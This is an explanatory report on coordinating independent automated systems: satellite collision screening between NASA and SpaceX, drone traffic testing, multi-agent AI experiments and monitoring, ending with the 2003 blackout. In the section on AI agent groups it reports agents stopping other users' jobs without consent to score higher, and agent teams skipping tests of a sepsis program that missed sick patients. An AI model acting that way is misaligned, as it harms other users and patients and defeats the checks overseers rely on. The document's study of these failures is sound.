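NASA had a practical reason to work on this. It had booked Starling, four small satellites that test autonomous formation flying, on a shared launch due to release them at 550 kilometres, in the middle of the Starlink fleet. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit but still expected close approaches to Starlink satellites. Operators usually handle these by telephone and email, and NASA says planning and carrying out a manoeuvre this way can take several days.

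### How the Starling-Starlink service works

NASA and SpaceX designed a central screening service, drawing at first on NASA's software for drone traffic, and SpaceX built it. The service keeps the latest planned path of every participating satellite. Operators can submit a new path in three ways.

| Submission | What it means | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator is exploring this path | Sends the results only to that operator and keeps the old path on record |
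| Candidate-definitive | The operator will fly this path if it is clear | Adopts the path if no conjunction exceeds the operator's chosen limit, and otherwise keeps the old one |
| Definitive | The operator intends to fly this path whatever the screening finds | Adopts the path and alerts every operator it affects |

An operator can also submit a ranked list of candidate-definitive paths, and the service adopts the highest-ranked one that is clear. This suits operators that cannot contact their satellites often enough to try one path after another. An operator with continuous contact may prefer to submit definitive paths and revise them as problems appear.

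The designers wanted results in under a minute so that a satellite could complete the exchange during a single contact with the ground. During that contact, the satellite must send down its plan, the operator must turn the plan into a trajectory and submit it, and the results must go back up. The service saves time by first discarding pairs of satellites whose orbits never come near each other.

If a close approach is riskier than either operator accepts, the service lists it on a shared board in one of three states.

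- **None** means that neither operator has taken a position. An operator that is running out of time can see this and claim the encounter itself.
- **Claimed** means that one operator has accepted the duty and will soon submit a new path. The other should hold its published course. If it changes course anyway, it may have to make an avoidance manoeuvre of its own.
- **Refused** means that an operator has declined the duty.

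Once the claiming operator submits a path that removes the danger without creating another, the service greys out the entry but keeps it visible until the satellites have passed each other. If solar activity shifts their paths and the risk rises again, the service reopens the entry.

A claim gives the two machines different roles, as the two-machine model requires. If both operators claim at almost the same moment, a central database can still assign different roles by accepting only the earlier claim, but each operator then has to wait for confirmation before moving.

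### Why the designers rejected a central rulebook

The designers originally wanted everyone to use candidate-definitive submissions. The service would have rejected any path that conflicted with one already on record, much as the American drone scheme requires operators to resolve conflicts before registering a flight. Rejecting a drone's plan keeps it on the ground, but rejecting a satellite's path can't stop it because it is already in orbit. Hejduk and colleagues realised that the service would have to accept the path of a satellite that could not manoeuvre, and that solar storms would create conflicts between paths that had been clear at first.

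First come, first served also penalises operators for sharing good data. Suppose a solar storm puts two satellites on a dangerous course, and one operator updates its trajectory hourly while the other updates daily. The operator with hourly updates will probably be first to submit a path that reveals the conflict. The service will reject that path, so the more diligent operator has to move. Requiring everyone to update at the same intervals would make the duty to move depend on tiny differences in submission times.

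The designers also considered a rulebook that the service would apply. To make good decisions, the service would need details of each fleet that companies may want to keep secret, and every operator would have to accept its logic. It would also have to keep up with private agreements, including those between SpaceX and OneWeb, a rival internet-satellite company, covering OneWeb satellites that climb or descend through the Starlink fleet. During busy periods, operators might want to divide the work in daily meetings.

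National politics makes a common rulebook even harder to agree on. The European Union, Japan, India and Australia are building their own traffic centres, and Newman and Hejduk think it highly unlikely that even these will agree on a single set of rules, let alone with Russia and China. A central service could not compel a foreign operator to obey anyway. It might also send an order to an operator whose ground station had failed, and the other operator would not know that the order had not been received. On the shared board, both operators can see that nobody has claimed the encounter.

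The designers therefore left enforcement to the national agencies that license satellites. Each agency can check the board's history to see whether its operators followed its rules. It doesn't need to consider which satellite moved, as long as one did when necessary and both operators agreed to the arrangement.

These are good reasons not to attempt a single worldwide rulebook, but weaker reasons not to have a default rule. The service could apply a short rule to pairs of operators that have no agreement, and drop it once they register one. Without a default, these operators start every encounter with no rule for deciding who must act.

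### Refusals, waiting and the choice of host

An operator may have a good reason to refuse. Its satellite may have no thrusters or a temporary fault, or the conjunction may have appeared too late to plan a manoeuvre. The operator may also consider the risk too small, since the board lists encounters that exceed either operator's threshold. But an operator can also refuse every time because it would rather not take part. A response of "refused" does not distinguish these cases, so the service should ask for the reason, and licensing agencies should check a sample of the reasons against tracking data.

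Hejduk and colleagues point out that an explicit refusal at least lets the other operator act at once and complain afterwards. This works well if the other satellite can move. It does less to stop an operator from refusing hundreds of times and leaving its neighbours to use their own fuel, because only that operator's licensing agency can penalise it, and the agency may have little interest in protecting foreign satellites.

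Waiting is harder to police because it can look like ordinary caution. Suppose operator A has to commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before the closest approach, while B can wait until 12 hours before. If B says nothing, A has to act or trust that B will. The designers admit that B could avoid every manoeuvre this way, and they leave licensing agencies to write guidance on sharing the work fairly.

Still, waiting doesn't only shift the burden; it also saves fuel. Suppose 100 encounters exceed the threshold a day ahead, but better tracking leaves only 20 above it 12 hours later. A would make 100 manoeuvres, 80 of them unnecessary, while B would make 20. Operators that want to minimise manoeuvres should therefore let B move, perhaps in return for payment or some other concession from A.

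A rival operator might reasonably hesitate to depend on SpaceX for both its warnings and the record of who behaved well. SpaceX runs the service and also owns most of the satellites that other operators have to avoid in low orbit. The service hides a candidate path from other participants, but whoever runs the server could in principle read it. Kayhan Space, whose Satcat service can send trajectories to SpaceX's interface, tells its customers that Starlink's systems and policies govern what happens next.

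Newman and Hejduk suggested that a neutral country could host such a service, and that the US Commerce Department might take over SpaceX's. They also planned an audit trail that anyone could inspect. According to SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, only satellite operators can use the programming interface, so regulators and researchers would need some other access. The US government's TraCSS is a slower alternative for screening. Its test users could get results in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2*.

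### What the flight test showed

NASA and SpaceX delayed the experiment, originally planned for January 2024, by about five months because one of the four Starling satellites needed frequent software restarts. They planned to set the collision threshold artificially low so that fairly harmless encounters would trigger the system. People would watch the automated process and could stop it. Staff would handle any serious encounter manually, outside the experiment.

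In the test, Starling accepted the duty through the service, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. NASA first described this as resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite, but in a page revised in March 2026 it called it a "conjunction simulation test". The two descriptions are consistent if Starling really moved but the satellites were never in much danger, as planned.

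The test showed that two operators' automated systems could exchange plans, assign the duty to move and produce a manoeuvre, but not what happens when an operator refuses, when both wait, or when rivals disagree about the risk. NASA and SpaceX were partners with an existing agreement, and one of the fleets had only four satellites. The test plan set targets for screening speed and for detecting nearly all serious conjunctions, but NASA's two accounts give no figures for either.

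More than a dozen operators have since taken part in a closed trial of the service, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, and SatNews (2026) reported that SpaceX opened it to outside operators in August 2026. The service is free, and operators that submit their own trajectories also receive warnings from Stargaze, a tracking system that uses about 30,000 navigation cameras on Starlink satellites.

The tracking also helps when satellite operators share no information. In late 2025, SpaceX expected a Starlink satellite to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre that cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX says that Stargaze detected the change and that the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the detection. If screening had run only every eight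 hours, the warning could have come after the satellites had passed each other.

### Starlink's manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026

In its July 2026 filing to the US communications regulator, the FCC, SpaceX reported 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation, or about 36 and 46 a year per satellite. The total was 39% higher than the 148,696 that KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, gives for the previous six months. This rise is a poor measure of risk, because a bigger fleet or a stricter threshold for manoeuvring would increase the count even if space were no more dangerous.

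SpaceX said that, outside its agreements on transiting satellites, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. This does not mean that those operators neglected their duty, because SpaceX will usually have moved before they have any reason to. Its collision-risk threshold for moving, 3 in 10 million, is more than 300 times stricter than the usual one. The total number of Starlink manoeuvres also includes those made to avoid debris and dead satellites, which cannot move.

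SpaceX's caution thus settles many encounters without discussion, though it requires extra manoeuvres. Other operators also come to depend on that caution. If SpaceX relaxed its threshold to save fuel, they could have to act in many encounters of a kind SpaceX had always handled, and their staff and software might be unprepared.

The filing also lists the ten satellites that Starlink avoided most often. Together they accounted for 13,541 manoeuvres, about 6.5% of the total. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809, almost ten a day. Four of the ten belong to the Earth-imaging company Satellogic, so a single agreement with it could cover more than 5,000 manoeuvres every six months.

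SpaceX reported all these figures itself. Its demand that competitors report too has some merit, because without comparable reports nobody can tell whether other operators move their satellites too rarely or SpaceX moves its own too often.

### Dividing responsibility by time

SpaceX uses a different arrangement when another company's satellite passes through Starlink's working orbits. The other company must act while the closest approach is still far off, but the duty passes to SpaceX nearer the time. If the other company fails to act, or only partly removes the danger, SpaceX can still move its own satellite.

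Suppose the handover comes 12 hours before the closest approach. The transiting satellite fails to remove the danger in 5% of encounters, and Starlink fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000 encounters. The real figure could be much worse, because a shared cause such as bad trajectory data could defeat both operators at once.

This arrangement is similar to the deadline Robin Dickey proposed for right-of-way rules, but it gives the early duty to the transiting satellite, which is often the one needing more time to plan. The two operators need not contact each other every time one of them acts. As with Dickey's deadline, though, the transiting satellite must not manoeuvre after the handover. Although SpaceX can no longer avoid the work by waiting, the transiting operator can now do nothing and rely on the backup.

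The four signatories of AIAA's guide are more flexible about transiting satellites. They recommend giving the operator of the satellite already in place a greater say in which satellite moves, without requiring the newcomer to move. The operator of a highly automated fleet may prefer to steer around a slow newcomer itself, because it can then wait for better tracking and avoid unnecessary manoeuvres.

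SpaceX says dividing responsibility by time makes it hard to count how often other satellites moved. This makes it harder for regulators to audit fairness. A shared record of each handover and manoeuvre would help, even between operators that never use the board to negotiate.

### Missing and implausible trajectories

Every method of sharing the duty suffers from the missing, late and physically impossible trajectories that SpaceX reported. According to the same filing, some operators share a trajectory only before a planned manoeuvre or after radar has revealed a serious conjunction. Others publish trajectories that differ greatly from the satellite's actual path, or error estimates that are far too optimistic. SpaceX attributes some of these problems to unreliable thrusters and poor planning.

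SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators in particular often share neither trajectories nor contact details, although they run a significant share of the satellites that can manoeuvre. When SpaceX cannot reach an operator about a high-risk encounter, it moves its own satellite. Starcloud, which plans data centres in orbit, has promised the FCC that it will do the same when coordination is impossible. Moving is a sensible default when the other operator does not respond, but two companies that both follow this rule could each conclude that the other is unreachable and move at the same time.

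New satellites are a particular problem because the squadron may take from one day to several weeks after launch to catalogue and screen them. SpaceX reduces the risk by releasing its satellites at about 300 kilometres, where there is little other traffic, and by arranging temporary catalogue numbers in advance so that it can publish their trajectories sooner.

The AIAA guide recommends updating trajectories at least three times a day in low orbit, and again after any change of plan. SpaceX, which publishes Starlink's trajectories hourly, wants everyone to do the same. More frequent updates won't help much if the error estimates are wrong, so operators should also test those estimates. If errors follow a bell curve and the estimates are accurate, a satellite will be more than two standard deviations from its predicted position, along any one direction, about 5% of the time. If it is that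 far off 30% of the time, the operator is understating its errors, and its neighbours should allow more room.

### The SpaceX-OneWeb dispute of April 2021

OneWeb and SpaceX had to settle an encounter under these conditions, without a shared board. OneWeb launched 36 satellites on 25 March 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was climbing past Starlink-1546 when the US military squadron then responsible for screening issued an alert. According to OneWeb, the squadron predicted on 30 March that the two satellites would pass about 60 metres apart on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision. David Goldman, SpaceX's director of satellite policy, gave the FCC the following chronology in a letter with an attached fact sheet (Goldman, 2021).

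| Time (UTC) | What happened, according to SpaceX |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 18:26 | OneWeb emails SpaceX, which replies within minutes that its satellite can manoeuvre |
| 2 April, 12:20 | OneWeb asks for details. SpaceX says its satellites move at a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 12 hours before the closest approach |
| 2 April, 17:30 | In a call, OneWeb acknowledges that it understates its position errors. SpaceX offers to move, but both agree to wait for new data |
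| 2 April, 19:15 | No new military data has arrived. SpaceX advises waiting, but OneWeb decides to move and asks SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance |
| 2 April, 22:50 | OneWeb sends its plan. New military data then puts the risk below the usual thresholds |
| 3 April, 11:27 | OneWeb moves its satellite |

The satellites passed about 1.1 kilometres apart. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no close call, and that both companies agreed they had coordinated successfully.

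OneWeb's account changed between interviews. SpaceNews reported that Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled the automatic system so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and had therefore switched the system off. After the companies met the FCC on 20 April, SpaceX said OneWeb had offered to retract its incorrect statements. OneWeb denied making the offer and stood by its story, though it praised the exchange of data between the engineers.

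McLaughlin's first explanation matches SpaceX's, and it makes technical sense. Once OneWeb had chosen a new path, it needed the Starlink satellite to hold its course. If the automatic system had stayed on, it could have reacted to older data and moved Starlink-1546 into OneWeb's new path. The evidence therefore favours SpaceX's account of why it switched the system off, although the detailed chronology comes from SpaceX itself.

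OneWeb was less clearly wrong to move. It settled on the manoeuvre about 16 hours before carrying it out, when the latest military data was still alarming, and its manoeuvres took longer to plan than SpaceX's. The safe result does not mean OneWeb could have known the risk would fall. But its own data had contributed to the alarm by understating the errors, which exaggerates the danger when the predicted miss is as small as 60 metres.

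Both companies also had a commercial interest in the argument. SpaceX was asking the FCC for permission to lower the orbits of 2,825 satellites, and OneWeb opposed the request. On 14 April, OneWeb proposed that the FCC require SpaceX to coordinate closely with other operators and not rely solely on its automatic system. Gohd (2021) noted in *SpaceX and OneWeb satellites didn't have a close call in space* that no national or international body could have ordered either company to move its satellite.

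With the later NASA-SpaceX service, OneWeb could have claimed the duty to act in the encounter. SpaceX could then have kept Starlink-1546 on course for that encounter without switching off its protection against other objects. There would also have been a record of who claimed the duty and when. But a claim would not have corrected OneWeb's error estimates or settled whether to wait for better data.

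Other encounters with Starlink have led to similar disagreements. In September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite and complained of poor coordination. SpaceX blamed several factors that it said it had since addressed, and by April 2021 ESA's director of operations was calling the company "very cooperative". China told the United Nations in late 2021 that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), the United States disputed how close the satellites had come to the station. If the two governments disagreed about whether there was any danger to avoid, they could not have settled even a clear claim of responsibility.

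### Keeping case-by-case decisions reliable

Operators whose satellites will meet regularly should agree before launch on how to handle these encounters. AIAA's guide advises them to settle how they will communicate and divide the manoeuvres, and to sign any confidentiality agreements they need. They should also agree on which data to use if their risk estimates differ, and who must act if no one has taken responsibility for an encounter by the slower operator's last chance to move. Each operator also needs staff whom the other can reach at any hour.

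The operators can then check the record of claims for problems. If more encounters are reaching the slower operator's deadline unclaimed, that suggests someone is waiting on purpose. A claim that isn't soon followed by a new trajectory is more urgent, because the other operator is holding its course and expecting the claimant to act. The service should reopen such a claim automatically while the other satellite still has time to move.

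## Testing the combined system

Operators that have agreed on an interface and on who must act still need to test whether their machines work together. They usually start with a conformance test, which checks that one operator's system follows the shared interface as written. Passing this test doesn't show that the combined system is safe. For example, the flight plan that stopped the UK's automatic processing in 2023 complied with international rules. In the two-machine model, machines that were good at avoiding debris usually failed when they met each other.

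Knowing precisely how each machine behaves may not be enough to predict the combined result. In their server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol agents the same set of prompts in two arrangements. The nine agents in each group all received the same number in the first arrangement and nine different numbers in the second. The agents sent 160 of 216 jobs to the larger server in the first arrangement and 158 in the second, so a tester who examined them one at a time would have seen almost no difference. But none of the 24 groups with a common number completed all eight jobs that the servers could handle, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did.

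Operators therefore need to test at three levels.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Tests for 12 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system against the standard | Wrong formats, missing checks, late replies | Anything the standard leaves out | 12 |
| Two systems against each other | Different readings of the same field, clashing rules about who moves | Overload and chains of failures | 66 |
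| The whole population under load and failure | Congestion, chain reactions, a slow shared service | Combinations nobody thought to try | One for each traffic level, failure and mix of software versions |

Testing every pair of operators is manageable, since n operators form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but there are too many possible combinations of software versions to test them all. If each of the 12 operators might be running either an old or a new version, there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Operators can reduce this to 13 by upgrading one at a time in an agreed order.

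### How drone services qualify in the United States

NASA struggled to get the dozen or so independently built flight-planning services that teams brought to its drone trials working at a comparable quality, so it developed a standard set of checks, some of them automated. The American delivery-drone scheme now relies on the open-source InterUSS tests. The main test program runs a provider's service through scripted situations and checks its responses against ASTM's F3548 standard. InterUSS also supplies tests for the shared discovery service, including one under heavy load, and a mock provider that can stand in for a competitor. For some tests, a provider has to build extra connections that follow a design InterUSS (2022) publishes.

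To get a letter of acceptance, a provider also needs a drone operator to apply with, and the FAA does not pair providers with operators. The two describe the service, how the operator will use it and how they will manage the risks. If the FAA considers them eligible, they sign a memorandum with the agency. The provider then shows how its service meets each requirement and submits its InterUSS report for the FAA's review.

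An FAA approval letter covers one provider's service. In Airspace Link's letter, dated 23 September 2025, the FAA confirmed that the company's service effectively reduces the risk of drones hitting each other, according to the company statement in Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace Link receives FAA approval for UTM service provision*. Under the proposed Part 146, providers would need certification instead of a letter.

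Some of the evidence behind a letter doesn't come from tests. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), its checklist for reviewers, lets a provider simply declare how it handles priority between flights. The checklist says the method for checking that a provider changes only its own plans still needs development. It marks the test for dealing with an unresponsive provider as not applicable, because the scheme does not label providers as unavailable. That looks like a serious gap, since failed systems stopped other members from starting new flights during the scheme's first year.

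### What joint rehearsals added

In the FAA's field test of 2022–23, each provider ran the InterUSS tests alone and then rehearsed with the others. The rehearsals revealed several problems that the FAA describes as previously unknown to the industry. Providers had to fix how their services handled priority flights, monitored drones that strayed, and rerouted drones in the air. Some of the solo testing overlapped with the first rehearsals, so completed tests had not missed all of these problems. But the InterUSS tests covered only part of the standard at the time, and the FAA concluded that providers might also benefit from testing as a group.

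The New York test site made its rehearsals harder gradually. The first had 76 flights and was limited to a few scenarios a day so that staff could trace each fault. The second, six weeks later, had 335 flights.

The field test also did not check whether participants would accept bad messages. The organisers had planned for one participant to send some on purpose, but dropped this from the final plan. Providers signed 99% of the messages that needed a digital signature, and receivers could validate more than 99.9% of those signatures. These results show that honest providers could sign messages correctly, but give little evidence about whether any of them would have rejected a forgery.

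### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers first studied groups of language models in simple games about shared resources, such as the fishery and pasture in GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024). Such resources are hard to share. Suppose, for example, that five boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Each boat can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the boats empty the lake in the third. The models in GovSim usually failed in much the same way. Paliskara and colleagues point out, however, that such studies measure a payoff in a game, not a result a user would notice.

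In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues used more practical tasks. They compared one agent for each user with a single agent for everyone across 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times. They tested five models from three developers. The tasks included the shared computing budget and software approvals described earlier, as well as making clinic appointments and arranging group orders and bookings.

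In the clinic, every slot was already full. To succeed, agents had to book an urgent patient before a deadline and find a new appointment for whoever lost a slot. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the single agent's 96.8%. When the facts arrived over two to five calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's was 92.6%. A tester who tried only the one-call version would have seen little difference between separate agents and a single agent.

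Small tests can mislead in the same way. In the shared-computing task, 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took action in groups of four, but only 25% in groups of sixteen. The larger groups had different jobs, so size may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is a good reason to test with as many agents as the operators expect to run.

A good total score can also hide bad conduct. In the same task, agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. If operators judged the test only by the amount of work completed, they would reward agents for sabotaging their neighbours. (Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

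The remedies that worked were specific to each task. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the group orders and bookings, the problem was that agents often committed before reading their messages. Someone had sent the committing agent the key request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases without changes, 45.5% succeeded. Putting one agent in charge of checkout raised this only to 47.4%, while blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

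### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail together when they share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least

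(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams usually gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 points with Opus 4.6 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

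Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, and when they discovered that it would miss sick patients, they tried to fix it less often. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix. This finding is a statistical association based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and it was much weaker in a second task of recommending news articles.

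Peer review and group chat among the agents did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding the manager's written safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points. Those requirements alone raised the share by 15 points and did not make agents test more, so they probably just made each agent more cautious.

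### How far this applies to independent firms

A safety lead who can rewrite everyone's code is realistic within one company but not among competitors. A closer parallel is another of the researchers' experiments, in which agents wrote consulting proposals and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, this change alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Competing operators could similarly appoint an outside test director who can't change their software but can withhold approval of the combined system.

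The numbers don't transfer to independent firms. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and each team used a single model and had a shared goal. Independent firms use different suppliers, keep trade secrets and have reasons to mislead each other. Different models might avoid making the same mistake at once, but they might also misunderstand each other more often. *Worse Together* is closer to the real situation because its agents served users with different aims. It also covered several developers' models, but it reports the results one model at a time, and its users had no company secrets or contracts to protect.

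These experiments are most useful as a source of test scenarios. They show that certain failures can happen and what tends to hide them, but not how often those failures would happen between a particular airline's agent and a particular airport's.

### When to test again

Operators can't assume that a test result will still hold after a software update. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator that switched models could therefore make its agents much safer or much less safe when working with other agents, and tests of the new model alone wouldn't show which.

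F3548 accounts for updates by requiring providers to be able to test both their deployed software and versions they have not yet released. Zoldi describes tests between pairs of providers that check whether one provider's new release disrupts the others. Authorities can keep running the InterUSS tests after a provider joins, according to *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024), an article from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services.

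A governance agreement should require a new test after any of these events:

- **An operator changes its software.** For AI agents, this includes the model, its instructions and its tools. The operator should retest alone and then with each of the others.
- **The common rules or the shared service change.** Everyone retests, because a new reading of one field can affect every pair.
- **A new operator joins, or traffic passes the highest level tested.** The whole population needs a new test under load.
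- **An incident or near miss occurs that no test predicted.** The operators add it to the scenarios and run them all again.

Small updates can go through automated pair tests overnight. If every minor correction required a full rehearsal, operators would put off corrections, including those that fix dangerous faults.

### Testing systems that nobody else can inspect

An engineer who doubts a component built by their own company can read its code. In a federation, each organisation loses what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach", so the engineer can only send messages to a rival's system and watch the replies. The replies show how that version of the system behaved that day in the situations tested. A rival could even tune its software to the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleaner when they detected an emissions check.

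Operators can bring their real systems together in a shared test environment, or each can test against simulated counterparties.

| | Joint exercise | Simulated counterparties |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because every company must supply staff and systems at the same time | Lower per run once someone has built and updated the simulation |
| Secrecy | Rivals can observe how a system responds | An operator can test in private |
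| Realism | Real software and real misunderstandings, but few runs | Many runs, but only the behaviour its builders thought of |

The biggest weakness of a simulated counterparty is that it reflects its builder's reading of the rules. Kenul (2025), in *Global Standards, Open Source, Risk and the Forging the New Digital Airspace*, reported from an InterUSS workshop that automated tests can show regulators whether providers interpret a standard consistently. But if the test's author has misread a field, providers can all pass by making the same mistake. Simulation can also be slow. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once in every arrangement takes about 370 hours if they are run one at a time.

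A good compromise is to connect the companies' real software but simulate the vehicles. The Virginia test site did this in its first rehearsal for the FAA's field test. The providers took part remotely and joined a conference call. Each provider had to work with the others' actual services, but no drones were at risk.

Between exercises, each operator could host a test copy of its system that the others can query without seeing how it works. The operators would need to check that the copy matches the deployed version, for instance by replaying past encounters and comparing its responses with the real system's. They should also have a neutral body run the test environment. The FAA recommended considering a neutral host even for the server that issues the providers' digital passes, because a provider in that role could have a conflict of interest.

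### A test plan for four operators

Suppose companies A, B and C fly delivery drones over a city, with up to 100 flights in the air at once. They share one discovery service and have appointed an outside test director. Company D then applies to join.

| Stage | Scenarios | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | The automated tests, forged signatures, expired passes, repeated requests, and a landmark of known altitude | D passes every required test, rejects every bad message, keeps processing good ones, and reports the altitude to within a metre |
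| D with A, B and C in turn | Both plan the same crossing at once, each has priority in turn, and one stops replying midway | No conflicting plans in 3,000 varied encounters per pair, and both records agree on who gives way |
| All four, with simulated drones | 150 flights at once, a sudden airspace closure, a failed discovery service, and D falling silent during the closure | No conflicting plans, 99% of airborne drones that need a new plan get one within 30 seconds, and no company waits more than twice as long as another |
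| All four, with real drones | A few flights over empty land, then more, with one unannounced failure a day | The same criteria, and each company can halt new launches within a minute |

The figure of 3,000 encounters comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each run fails with probability p. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. So if 3,000 runs produce no failures, the operators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, at least for encounters like those they tested. Thirty runs without a failure, about the number behind each sepsis result, would only rule out failure rates above roughly 10%. If a run fails, the company responsible fixes the fault and the count for that pair restarts from zero.

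The test director should keep some scenarios secret until the day, so that nobody can prepare for them specifically, and should refuse or postpone D's admission if:

- D fails a required test and can't correct the fault within the agreed period
- D tests one version of its software and plans to deploy another
- D withholds the records needed to explain a failure
- D's system gets a better result by breaking a rule, for example by cancelling another company's plan
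- D has no reliable way to stop its own launches.

D's business model, an unusual design, or the prospect of lower prices should not count against it. The director should also give written reasons for any refusal and a date for another attempt.

The hardest case is a joint test that fails even though every company followed the rules. The fault is then in the common rules, and the four companies should correct them together, although A, B and C might want to blame D because nothing went wrong before it arrived. In the meantime, the director could admit D with a cap on its flights that keeps total traffic within a level at which the four have passed the joint test.

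## Monitoring the whole system and stopping it

Joint tests cover only the combinations someone thought to try, so operators also have to watch the combined system while it runs and be able to stop it.

### Why every operator can see normal behaviour

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a purchasing agent in the same marketplace, and each agent places an order in 2% of minutes. On average, 20 agents order in any given minute. If n agents act independently and each orders with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of orders is

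√(np(1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4,

so a minute with more than 40 orders is rare. Now suppose the agents run on similar models and react to the same prices, so that any two agents' decisions have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation becomes

√(np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

With ρ = 0.05, that is about 32, seven times as large. The marketplace will now occasionally receive 100 or more orders in a minute. Yet each agent still orders in 2% of minutes, so a firm that checks its own records finds the order rate it expects. Two firms that compared their records would need more than a day of minute-by-minute data to detect a correlation this weak.

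Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. In their example, agents shop for energy or insurance, and none of them does anything its owner would object to. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price too.

To notice and stop this, a system-wide monitor needs pooled data, a measure of how much operators are acting together, a legal right to the data, and authority to give orders. North America's electricity grid had some of the data in 2003 but little of the rest.

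### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the regional body that watches over several companies' grids, was MISO. The neighbouring utility, AEP, had a different coordinator, PJM.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid was still secure at 15:05 and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes after each loss to make the grid secure again, but FirstEnergy's control room operators did not know they had a problem.

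FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The computer running it failed at 14:41, and its work, including the stalled program, moved to a backup that failed 13 minutes later. The computers paged the company's IT staff, who restarted one of them but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. The paper charts there kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last recorded value. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarms, so its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally.

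FirstEnergy's system was still sending accurate data to two other organisations, MISO and AEP. AEP's staff telephoned FirstEnergy several times about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no record of the event and used their outdated information to discount such warnings. MISO received signals that equipment had disconnected, but its staff had to look up which line each signal referred to, and they missed the signals. MISO was also using old data in a tool meant for real-time monitoring. PJM and MISO had no agreed procedure for when one of them noticed a danger in the other's area.

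MISO's authority was also unclear, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have authorized MISO to direct it. The Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued orders anyway.

At 16:05:57 a fourth main line disconnected, though nothing had touched it. The line's protective relay, an automatic switch, detects short circuits by dividing the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio normally indicates a short circuit. But an overloaded line on a weakened grid can also produce a low ratio. For instance, if the voltage falls by 10% and the current doubles, the ratio is 0.9/2, or 45% of normal. The relay worked as designed, but disconnecting the line moved its power to other lines and overloaded them, and their relays disconnected them too.

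The disconnections accelerated after 16:08:59, and the cascade ended about three minutes later. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

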